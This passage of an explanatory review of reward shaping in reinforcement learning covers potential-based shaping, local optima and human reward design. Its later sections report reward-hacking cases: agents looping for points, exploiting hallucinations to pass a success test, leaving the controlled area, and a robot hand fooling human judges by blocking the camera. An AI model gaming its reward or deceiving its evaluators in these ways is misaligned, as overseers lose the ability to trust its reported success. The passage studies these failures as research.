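Intuitively, in the undiscounted case, a shaping term that is not a difference of potentials can give different total rewards to two routes between the same pair of states. Someone can then construct a task in which the route with less shaping reward is slightly better, but the extra reward on the other route makes the agent prefer it. A designer who knows nothing about the task therefore needs the potential-based form to guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies. Another kind of term won't necessarily do harm in a particular task.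 Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, later characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a second way to understand the result. His note concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner moves the entry by a fraction of the error

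r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward it just received and the maximum runs over the actions available in the new state.

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. He proved that both make identical updates if they go through the same experiences.

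One step in the corridor shows why. The walker moves from cell 0 to cell 1 and receives a reward of −0.1. With shaping and a value table that starts at zero, the error is −0.1 + (0.6 − 0.3) + 0 − 0 = 0.2. Without shaping, but with starting values of 0.3 and 0.6 for the two cells, it is −0.1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.2. The error is the same whether the potential is added through the reward or through the table's starting values.

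The two learners also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing the entries within a state. The same Φ(s) is added to every entry in a state, so the differences between those entries don't change. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions meet this condition.

On this view a potential is a first guess about how good each state is, and experience gradually corrects it. A wrong guess doesn't change the goal, but it can slow learning a lot. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the learner has to reach a goal, which found that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can be exponential in the number of states and actions. That time is only polynomial if the starting values are too high and the environment is deterministic. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also notes that the guarantee concerns which policies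 are optimal, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

Wiewiora suggested that when values are stored in a table, the designer may as well initialize them with the potential instead of shaping the reward. A neural network has no table entries to set, so supplying the potential through the reward is often more convenient.

### Why the trap stays

Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on how its return compares with those of similar policies. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so these comparisons don't change. If always turning left beats every slightly different policy before shaping, it beats them by the same margin afterward.

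The gradient doesn't change either, because subtracting a constant from J does not alter its slope, so plateaus stay flat. Two learners, one with the shaping and one without, will therefore make the same updates if they start from the same parameters and follow the exact gradient.

In the corridor with the potentials above, the return is 0.1 for a walker that always steps left, about 0.008 for one with p = 0.4, and 0.4 for one that always steps right. Each return is 0.3 lower than before, so the dip between the exits is just as deep.

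A potential can't remove a local optimum, but it also can't create one, which helps the designer. The distance reward that trapped the learner in the U-shaped mazes of Trott and colleagues differed from a potential because it depended on where a failed episode ended, and nothing later cancelled it.

Even a perfect potential makes no difference to the exact gradient. Ng and colleagues singled out one choice as especially good, the highest return achievable from each state. In the corridor this is 0.7 at cell 0, 0.8 at cell 1 and 0.9 at cell 2. Adding the resulting term to the task reward gives

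- 0 for any step to the right, including the last one;
- −0.2 for a step to the left from cell 1 or 2;
- −0.3 for leaving by the near exit.

The best move in every cell is now obvious from the next reward alone. But the exact gradient depends on everything that follows an action under the current policy. A walker at p = 0 that tries one step right will immediately step back and then leave by the near exit as usual. The detour still reduces its return by 0.2, as it did without shaping.

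### Where the help comes from

Potential-based shaping speeds up learning in many experiments, so the benefit must come from how real learners differ from exact gradient ascent. Real learners estimate the gradient from samples, often rely on a learned value function, and learn from data that depend on which states they visit.

Noise is the easiest of these to analyse. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyse shaping using the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the advantage is unchanged for every policy.

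With shaping, the sum of rewards that the learner observes from a state s onward equals the original sum minus Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as a baseline, a number that the learner subtracts from each outcome before judging the action. A baseline that depends only on the state doesn't bias the gradient estimate, and a well-chosen one makes it less noisy. Actor-critic methods already subtract a learned value function for this purpose. A hand-written potential probably helps most early in training, while the learned function is still inaccurate.

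Schulman and colleagues then apply a steeper discount to the shaped rewards, γλ instead of γ, with λ between 0 and 1. Their estimator uses the learned value function as the potential. At λ = 1 the estimate is unbiased but noisy. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but bias the estimate unless the potential equals the current policy's value function.

The steeper discount multiplies each reward by a further factor k for every step of delay, so the shaping rewards no longer cancel and a potential can influence the direction of learning. With the corridor's perfect potential, a walker at p = 0 gets −0.3 for leaving at once and −0.2k − 0.3k² for stepping right, back, and then out. Stepping right therefore looks better whenever k is below about 0.72. At k = 0, where only the next reward counts, moving right looks best in every cell, and the walker goes straight to the far exit.

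So a good potential can free a short-sighted learner from a local optimum where an exact learner would stay stuck. The theorem doesn't cover the short-sighted learner, and a misleading potential could push it the wrong way by the same mechanism. The effect fades as the learner's value function improves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the value function exactly accounts for the potential, the errors that drive learning are identical to those without shaping.

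Shaping can also help by guiding exploration. When the task gives reward only at the goal, a learner that has never reached the goal has no basis for choosing where to explore first. A good potential provides one and reduces the time the learner spends in unpromising places, though a misleading potential draws it away from the places worth exploring.

### A test with two kinds of distance

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials directly in 160 training runs with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. One of their tasks, LavaCrossing, is a 9 × 9 grid crossed by a line of lava with a single opening. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and the layout changes every episode.

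One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and another was the length of the shortest path around the lava. A control condition rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, so the rewards didn't cancel out. The figures below are for the larger of two fields of view, with ten runs for each reward.

| Reward used in training | Average success rate over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes that ended in lava |
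|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56% | 1 | 22.5% |
| With straight-line potential | 45% | 3 | 53.3% |
| With shortest-path potential | 84% | 0 | 28.9% |
| With one-sided bonus | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline significant with this view and clearer with the smaller one. The straight-line potential made no reliable difference to success. Without shaping, most failures came from not finding the opening. In an analysis of five runs, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time had never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, so it helped with this problem. But it also required a map of each layout, which the agent never saw, so most of the navigation problem was solved before training began.

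The lava deaths are a side effect of setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earns about +0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. An untrained agent responds to the +0.5 first, but the best policy still avoids the lava because the total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal.

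The shortest-path potential made learning less reliable on an easier task, with a wall in place of the lava and the smaller view. Three of ten runs with it never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. In the failed runs, wandering until time ran out brought more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal, because standing still earns a small shaping reward when the potential is negative and rewards are discounted. This may not fully explain the failures, since two of ten runs still failed when Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential so that standing still was penalized, and they leave the cause open.

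### Running robots and hand-drawn maps

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) observed in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful robot learning still used direct rewards, which are given at every step for being in a good state. This makes it doubtful, at least in robotics, that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper, as claimed in lecture slides from Brown University (2024).

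They tested both approaches on a simulated two-legged robot learning to run. The basic reward was for matching a commanded speed and moving smoothly. They added three readable terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and a tidy leg posture. One version added these terms directly to the reward, and another used the same formulas as potentials and rewarded only improvement. They ran each version, and the basic reward alone, ten times.

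All three reached similar performance. The potential-based version was slightly faster and slightly better, but Jeon and colleagues call the difference marginal. Its results were also more consistent across runs, with a variance of 0.95 in the final reward, against 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 for the basic reward. Its larger advantage was that it was less sensitive to the weight of each term. When they varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their usual values, the potential-based terms worked over nearly the whole range, whereas heavy direct terms made the robot favor holding the rewarded posture over running. The designer therefore had less tuning to do, which may matter more in practice than speed.

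With the basic reward alone, the robot usually ran with its legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues think that this gave it stability early in training, and the habit persisted even though it made fast turns harder. Both kinds of shaping corrected it. This is the closest the benchmark comes to an escape from a local optimum, and it isn't a clean test of the theory. Discounting the potential had made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term while the learner itself used 0.99. The difference can be written out:

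Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The robot received an exact potential-based term plus a direct reward at one hundredth of its strength. That small direct reward could have changed the ranking of some gaits. It is equally possible that the shaping steered the robot away from the inward gait before the policy settled on it.

Posture terms are easy to write, but a potential for a long task is harder because it has to reflect how much of the task remains. Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, derive such a potential from a simplified model that a person could sketch. In their tasks, a simulated agent slides around a walled arena and drags objects with a magnet. One model divides the arena into squares, and a coarser one contains only rooms, doors and facts such as "the agent is near the key". A planner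 finds the lowest-cost route to the goal in the model, and the potential is minus the cost of that route.

With the model of squares, the full method had the highest success rates on all four training tasks, averaged over five runs. The room model was enough for a task of fetching a key and unlocking a door. It failed in a U-shaped maze and in a lava task because each is a single room, so the potential barely changed as the agent moved.

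The full method also gives the agent a subgoal, which is the next square or room to head for. Shaping without these subgoals did as well in the U-shaped maze and nearly as well in the task with the key, but it struggled on tasks whose layout varied more. Some of the full method's success therefore comes from the planner. The planner can also fail when the sketch is too simple. In one version of the model of squares, an agent in a doorway could be on either side of a locked door, and the planner sometimes set subgoals that were impossible to reach. The researchers wrote these models themselves, so the study doesn't show how well other people would write them.

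### Terms that do remove the trap

A learner that follows the exact gradient can escape a local optimum only if the shaping term makes some neighbouring policy better than the one where the learner is stuck. This reverses the ranking of those two policies, which a potential-based term can never do. The best policy can remain the best, provided that the term does not raise any other policy's return, relative to the best policy's, by more than the original gap between them.

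Close to p = 0 in the corridor, a small increase in p mostly adds round trips to cell 1, each of which lowers the return by 0.2. A shaping term therefore reverses the gradient, and meets the first part of this requirement, only if it adds more than 0.2 per trip.

The most obvious shaping term is a bonus for every step to the right. The bonus has to exceed 0.2, but then every round trip yields a positive net reward, and a walker that can choose separately in each cell does best by never leaving. The bicycle learner of Randløv and Alstrøm rode in circles for a similar reason. No size of bonus removes the local optimum without creating this problem. The same holds for any term that gives a fixed reward for a given move, because the trip that has to become worthwhile is a loop.

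A bonus for first arrivals avoids this because it depends on which cells the walker has already visited. Suppose the walker earns 0.3 the first time it reaches each cell to the right of the start, including the far exit.

| p | Return without bonus | Return with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.376 | 0.410 |
| 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.458 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| 0.7 | 0.454 | 1.028 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

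The return now rises all the way to 1.6 without the dip. The far exit also remains best for a walker that chooses separately in each cell. Walking to cell 2, collecting 0.6 and returning to the near exit gives a total of only 0.6. No other policy can get closer to the best one's return, because the best one already collects every bonus. Once p passes about 0.4, the original return also rises with p, so the designer could withdraw the bonus without sending the walker back.

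This bonus is closely related to a potential. If the potential is 0.3 for each new cell the walker has reached, the bonus equals each increase in the potential. Potential-based shaping would also reset the potential to zero at the exit, which deducts the total bonus the walker has received. The theorem needs that deduction to guarantee that the goal is unchanged, but the deduction also brings back the local optimum.

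Instead, the designer's knowledge of the corridor protects the goal. If the designer is wrong about the direction and adds a bonus of 0.3 the first time the agent reaches the cell on the left, always stepping left earns 0.7, as much as always stepping right. With any larger bonus, taking the near exit becomes the best policy.

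## How does a helpful reward term turn into a wrong objective?

In the corridor, a designer can list the possible routes, add up the rewards on each, and confirm that a first-arrival bonus leaves the far exit best. Few real tasks are small enough to check this way. The designer writes a term with one behaviour in mind, but the learner may find another that earns more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built them. Sixteen are new and come from the researchers themselves, and several concern rewards that someone had added to help.

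A badly chosen term can cause a specification error, where an unwanted behaviour becomes the best policy under the training reward. It can also create a new local optimum on the way to the intended behaviour, even though that behaviour is still the best policy. Better exploration may free a learner from a local optimum, but with a specification error it only helps the learner find the unwanted behaviour sooner.

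### Rewards the learner can collect again and again

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their bicycle learner for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to a passage Klassen quotes from their paper, the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

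Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. To encourage the learner to head right, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each rightward move between positions. A step right now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so every round trip adds 1 to the total reward. Without a discount or a time limit, the learner can always get more reward by making another round trip before entering the goal.

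Whether the term does harm depends on the discount factor. Direct calculation from the leftmost position shows that at 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth about 103 and stepping back and forth forever about 51, so the term is harmless. At 0.999, the values are about 106 and 501, so the learner does better by never reaching the goal. A designer could therefore test the term at 0.99, find nothing wrong, and trigger the fault later by raising the discount factor. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes the gain from stepping back and forth at any discount factor this close to 1. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to terms that don't cancel out the way potential-based terms do.

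Something similar happened in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for testing cooperation, in which a separate learner controls each unit on one side. Its designers rewarded the learners for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that against the Protoss, a race whose shields recharge, the learners passed up chances to destroy enemy units, let the shields recover, and attacked again. When an enemy can't recover, the damage available to inflict limits the total reward from this term, but recharging shields remove that limit. The healing term in Pokémon Red had the same flaw, since it rewarded health regained and deducted nothing for health lost.

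Lecture slides from Brown University describe a soccer robot that earns a reward for getting the ball, and the accumulated reward for touching it outweighs the reward for scoring. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reports a measured case from a simulated match that the learner's team is losing. The striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from a distance. It ended up standing on the ball and scored 1.7 goals on average. A second striker, trained to push its total reward above a set threshold, couldn't reach it with the small rewards alone, so it learned to shoot and scored 74.

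The paper describes this as a misspecified reward. However, the second striker also earned more reward on average, which suggests that scoring was already the better policy under the training reward. If so, the small rewards had created a local optimum, and a learner that did not settle on collecting them could escape it. In Klassen's undiscounted bicycle example, a learner could not escape this way, because looping earns more reward than finishing.

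### Measuring something other than what the designer meant

The Pokémon agent that stood watching flowers could collect its exploration reward only once per image. Its developer, Whidden, wanted it to explore. At each step, the program compared a shrunken copy of the screen with the copies it had stored. If none was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the program stored the new image.

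In the account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, the term worked well at first, and the agent quickly found its way out of the starting room. It then got stuck in one part of the town. Whidden saw animated water, animated flowers and characters walking about there. Their combinations kept producing screens the program hadn't stored, so standing still earned more than walking to the next town. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

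Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but the program rewarded it for new images. A rule against rewarding the same image twice would not have helped, because every rewarded image was new. Raising the threshold works as long as moving to a new place changes the screen more than the animations do. Counting map coordinates instead, as Pleines and colleagues did, is safer, but an agent with only a camera may not have access to them.

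DeepMind (2020) describes a robot-arm task with a similar fault. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. In a finished stack, that face is one block's height above the table. Flipping the red block upside down on the table puts the face at the same height and is easier than stacking, so the agent learned to do that instead.

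### When the score takes the place of the goal

In NetHack, a game from 1987, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect this achievement, called Ascension, but agents reach it so rarely that they learn nothing if it is the only reward. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes down a level.

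At a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Dharna and colleagues count this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score worked as intended, and killing monsters is part of playing well, but it was a safer way to earn points than descending. This fault is harder to fix than Whidden's because removing the reward for monsters takes away a signal that the agent needs early on, and a designer who keeps it has to decide how much a monster is worth compared with a deeper level.

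The best-known case of this kind is the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), although nobody had added a shaping term there. OpenAI trained an agent on the game CoastRunners with the game's own score as the reward. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing.

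The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. It could not have scored as much by completing the course normally.

The targets are still much like a shaping term. The game's makers put them along the route to encourage players who already knew that the goal was to finish the race, but the agent received only the points. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have gone in circles without the lagoon or with a different layout of targets. A designer who checks only the reward formula can miss the problem, because the formula doesn't include the map or the time a target takes to reappear.

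### Treating a means as an end

Heading towards a goal, holding the ball and wearing down an enemy are useful because of what they lead to. A learner in such a state can expect reward later, so the state has a high value. A direct shaping term gives some of that expected value as immediate reward, as if the designer wanted the state for its own sake. The learner then has a reason to stay in a promising position instead of using it.

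Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this the conflation of reward and value. They build on a 2024 paper by Marklund and Van Roy about how people's choices mix what they want with what they expect. Write r for the true reward, V* for the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ for the reward used in training. Then r̂ conflates the two if, after a change of scale and the addition of a constant,

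r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where β is more than 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation, and at β = 1 the learner is trained on value alone.

Their example has three states. The learner runs for ever and tries to maximise its average reward per step.

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. A learner that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε, at each step.
- **The instrumental goal** has a reward of −1. The learner can stay there or move on.
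- **The terminal goal** has a large reward, M. The learner then returns to the common state.

Suppose that M is 100 and ε is 0.01. One full circuit takes 102 steps on average, nearly all of them in the common state. Now suppose that a designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to a twentieth of M, which is 5. Direct calculation gives these averages per step:

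| Policy | True reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going round to the terminal goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

The policy that is best under the training reward is the worst possible one under the true reward. The learner can collect the instrumental goal's bonus of 5 at every step, but the terminal goal's reward of 100 only about once in a hundred steps. Someone comparing only the two numbers might think the bonus modest, because the terminal reward is 20 times as large.

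With these numbers, a β of about 0.02 in the formula is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that with any amount of conflation, however slight, the worst policy becomes the best under the training reward once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way: states with high reward are hard to visit often, and some states with high value but little reward are easy to visit often. Many tasks that people write shaping terms for have both. Finishing a race or winning a battle ends the episode, so the learner can do it only once per episode, but it can hit targets or drain shields many times. A first-arrival bonus avoids the problem by removing the second property, since return visits earn nothing.

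The same knowledge does no harm in potential-based form. If the designer uses V* as the potential, the learner receives the rise in value when it reaches the instrumental goal and nothing more for staying there. Staying is then a losing policy because the true reward is −1 per step. The designer may be right in both versions that the state is promising, but the harmful version gives the learner the state's full value at every visit instead of only the change in value.

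Conflation can also occur when nobody writes a reward term. In a common form of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward that explains their choices. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the reward is fitted as if they judged only what happens within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons of single moves by people who judge value accurately, the fitted reward equals V* plus a constant.

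An agent trained on such a reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed at the top rung. It could keep collecting the learned reward there, whereas completing the level ends the game.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings, and they leave a more general result to later work. Conflation also doesn't explain every failure. In Whidden's Pokémon example, the flowers had no particular value for progress in the game, so the reward for watching them came from a faulty measurement, not from treating a means as an end.

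### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, is safe however hard the learner optimises it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the average return on the proxy while lowering the average return on the true reward.

Their main theorem shows that if the learner can adjust its policy continuously, as nearly all of the learners described so far can, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. When the learner can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist.

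A policy's average return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in how often the policy takes each action will increase one sum and reduce the other.

The corridor shows how strict the definition is. With the first-arrival bonus, moving from p = 0 to p = 0.3 raises the training return but lowers the task return, so the bonus is hackable even though it leads the walker to the better exit. Any term that removes a local optimum for exact gradient ascent must be hackable, because it has to reverse the ranking of two neighbouring policies. Potential-based terms never reverse a ranking, so they are unhackable.

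So the theorem rules out a guarantee for the terms most useful against local optima, but it doesn't show that they usually go wrong. It covers only whether a harmful change of policy exists, not how much harm the change does or whether training would end at the harmful policy. The 2026 result on conflation does address the amount of harm, but only for one small environment, where a slight error is enough to produce the worst outcome.

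### What happens when the learner gets better

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners exploit a flawed reward more. They built flawed proxy rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, then varied the learner's capability, for instance by using larger networks or training for longer. More capable learners often earned more proxy reward but less true reward.

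In one traffic task, the learner controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey. Pan and colleagues called such sudden changes in behaviour phase transitions. They make a proxy hard to test, because it can look sound with every small model a designer tries and fail with the next size up.

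Later cases partly fit this pattern. In 2024 Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. To guide it, they trained a separate reward model on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task where earlier methods had often failed.

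When the researchers looked at the agent's behavior, they found that it stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called the yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. Earlier agents in the same environment had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their extra reward had made the agent explore enough to reach rarer parts of the game. The flaw was in the task's own test for success, and the shaping reward probably helped the agent find it. This single case is weaker evidence than the comparisons by Pan and colleagues, because the agent differed from earlier ones in several ways at once.

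OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent to imitate human play from a huge number of videos, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment. It could not use the item, but the reward function still counted it. The agent learned to do this with the crafting table, and without a real table it could not go on to make a pickaxe.

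A version trained to imitate mainly the first minutes of play avoided this trap. The researchers thought it had stronger habits of gathering and crafting, so it reached the larger rewards that depend on real tools. If it later found the trick, using it would have meant losing those rewards. Knowing more about the intended route protected this learner even though the reward function still contained the error. More capability doesn't always mean more reward hacking, and it seems to matter whether the learner finds the loophole or the intended rewards first.

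### How far readability helps

In several of these cases, people found the fault quickly. Whidden looked at where his agent had stopped, saw what was moving, and changed one number. Dharna and colleagues also report a patch for the shield exploit. In both cases, a person could trace the behaviour to a clause of the reward and rewrite it. The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge was just as easy to see, but that reward was a trained network, so it had no clause about ladders to delete.

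This is a real advantage of writing a term in words, but collected anecdotes probably make it look larger than it is. They include only faults that someone noticed and understood, so they don't show how many faults went unnoticed or how often a readable term worked as intended.

Noticing a wrong objective also depends on watching the agents. In early StarCraft experiments without reward shaping, rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in program took over and fought for them, fairly competently. A reward for winning is about as readable as a reward can be, but the reward curve still didn't show the problem. Researchers would therefore need to watch the agents even if they removed every shaping term.

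Watching an agent isn't always enough to reveal a wrong objective. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video whether a robot hand was grasping an object, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp. The team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which they could do because they already knew what a real grasp was. If a person can't tell the intended result from an imitation of it, a readable reward term won't help them find the fault.

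A readable reward also makes a fault easier to explain than to predict. Anyone can understand the Oracle test, which checks whether the Oracle is next to the agent, but to predict its failure a reader would have had to think of hallucinations and the monster that causes them. Dharna and colleagues expect that as tasks become more complex, it will get harder to tell which feature of the environment an agent is responding to. The lagoon and the mold already show how much a designer needs to know about an environment to judge a one-line reward.

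Even an obvious fault can be hard to repair. Anyone could see the NetHack agents camping. Removing the healing term from Pokémon Red helped some agents but made others lose a useful habit. Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward favours getting a patient to resist a compulsion briefly, a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, so the system gets the most by repeating short exercises and never moving on to longer ones. A well-meaning provider would notice and fix that behaviour, but the system might then settle on another early step, which would need its own fix.

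## How good are people, and language models, at writing shaping terms?

Dharna and colleagues collected failures, but these can't show how often people write bad reward terms. Estimating that rate requires giving many people the same task and checking every reward they write. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a task small enough to check exactly.

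### An hour with a hungry agent

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to avoid hunger for as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and eating stops hunger for only one step. At each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it must then drink at the water before it can eat again.

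Thirty people at four American research universities took part. All but one were students, 17 of them doctoral, and everyone had either worked with reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and trained at least three agents. The reward was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

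None of them needed to shape the reward. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the task's own reward, which is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook also advises that a reward should state what to achieve and not how. Even so, 97% of the participants shaped it. They tried 4.1 different rewards each on average, and half of them named a specific fault at least once before changing a number. Others relied partly on guesswork or on things they had heard. (In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.)

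Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's discount factor. They checked whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the task's own reward. This test involves no learning from experience, so slow or unlucky training could not make a reward fail.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed with food and water in the closest corners, but only 14 passed in every layout. The other 16, or 53%, contained a specification error, so in at least some layouts a perfect learner would have done worse at the task by maximising the reward. Participants knew their reward had to work wherever the food and water were, but the program drew a new layout each time they trained an agent, so most probably saw only a few.

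### A reward for drinking forever

One participant, P25, explained the choice of numbers aloud. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1. Being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1. Of the two mixed states, P25 thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The submitted reward was:

- **hungry and thirsty:** −1.0
- **hungry, not thirsty:** 0.3
- **thirsty, not hungry:** −0.35
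- **neither:** 1.0

Each of these judgements is reasonable, since an agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat. But Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

A direct calculation shows why. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the longest route between food and water takes nine steps. Suppose that drinking at every step keeps thirst away, and that the agent makes one successful trip to the food and back:

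| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst comes, on average at the tenth step | 10 | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |

An agent that never leaves the water earns 0.3 a step, or 8.7 over the same 29 steps. The table also makes the trip look better than it is, because about six times in ten the agent becomes thirsty and has to turn back before it reaches the food.

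When the food is three steps away, a successful trip earns 6.85 in 17 steps, and drinking for that long earns 5.1. Someone who tested this reward only on nearby corners could easily miss the problem.

P25 had correctly ranked the states by how promising they are, but the agent receives a state's reward again at every step it spends there. This is the conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues describe. In this study, 83% of the participants at some point set rewards by asking how good it is to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the number of visits to a state matters. Booth and colleagues consider this conflation the main cause of the invalid rewards.

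Knowing the principle did not always help. Participant P23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But P23's reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

A small change can avoid the fault. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had earlier searched for the best-performing reward in a version of this task without a time limit. The reward they found gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 when it was not hungry. This reward still favours drinking over staying thirsty, but an agent that only drinks receives a small negative reward at every step.

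### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can encode the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm or settings its designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and badly on other data.

To see how common it is, they generated 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty from a fixed list of values, leaving out some that obviously made drinking the best policy. They trained Q-learning agents ten times on each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

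Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.04 to 0.12 between rankings of rewards made with different discount factors (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5), and 0.11 between rankings made with different learning rates. Discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means that the two rankings put a pair of rewards in the same order little more than half the time.

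Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs are too few to separate thousands of similar rewards precisely. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It again did far better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99.

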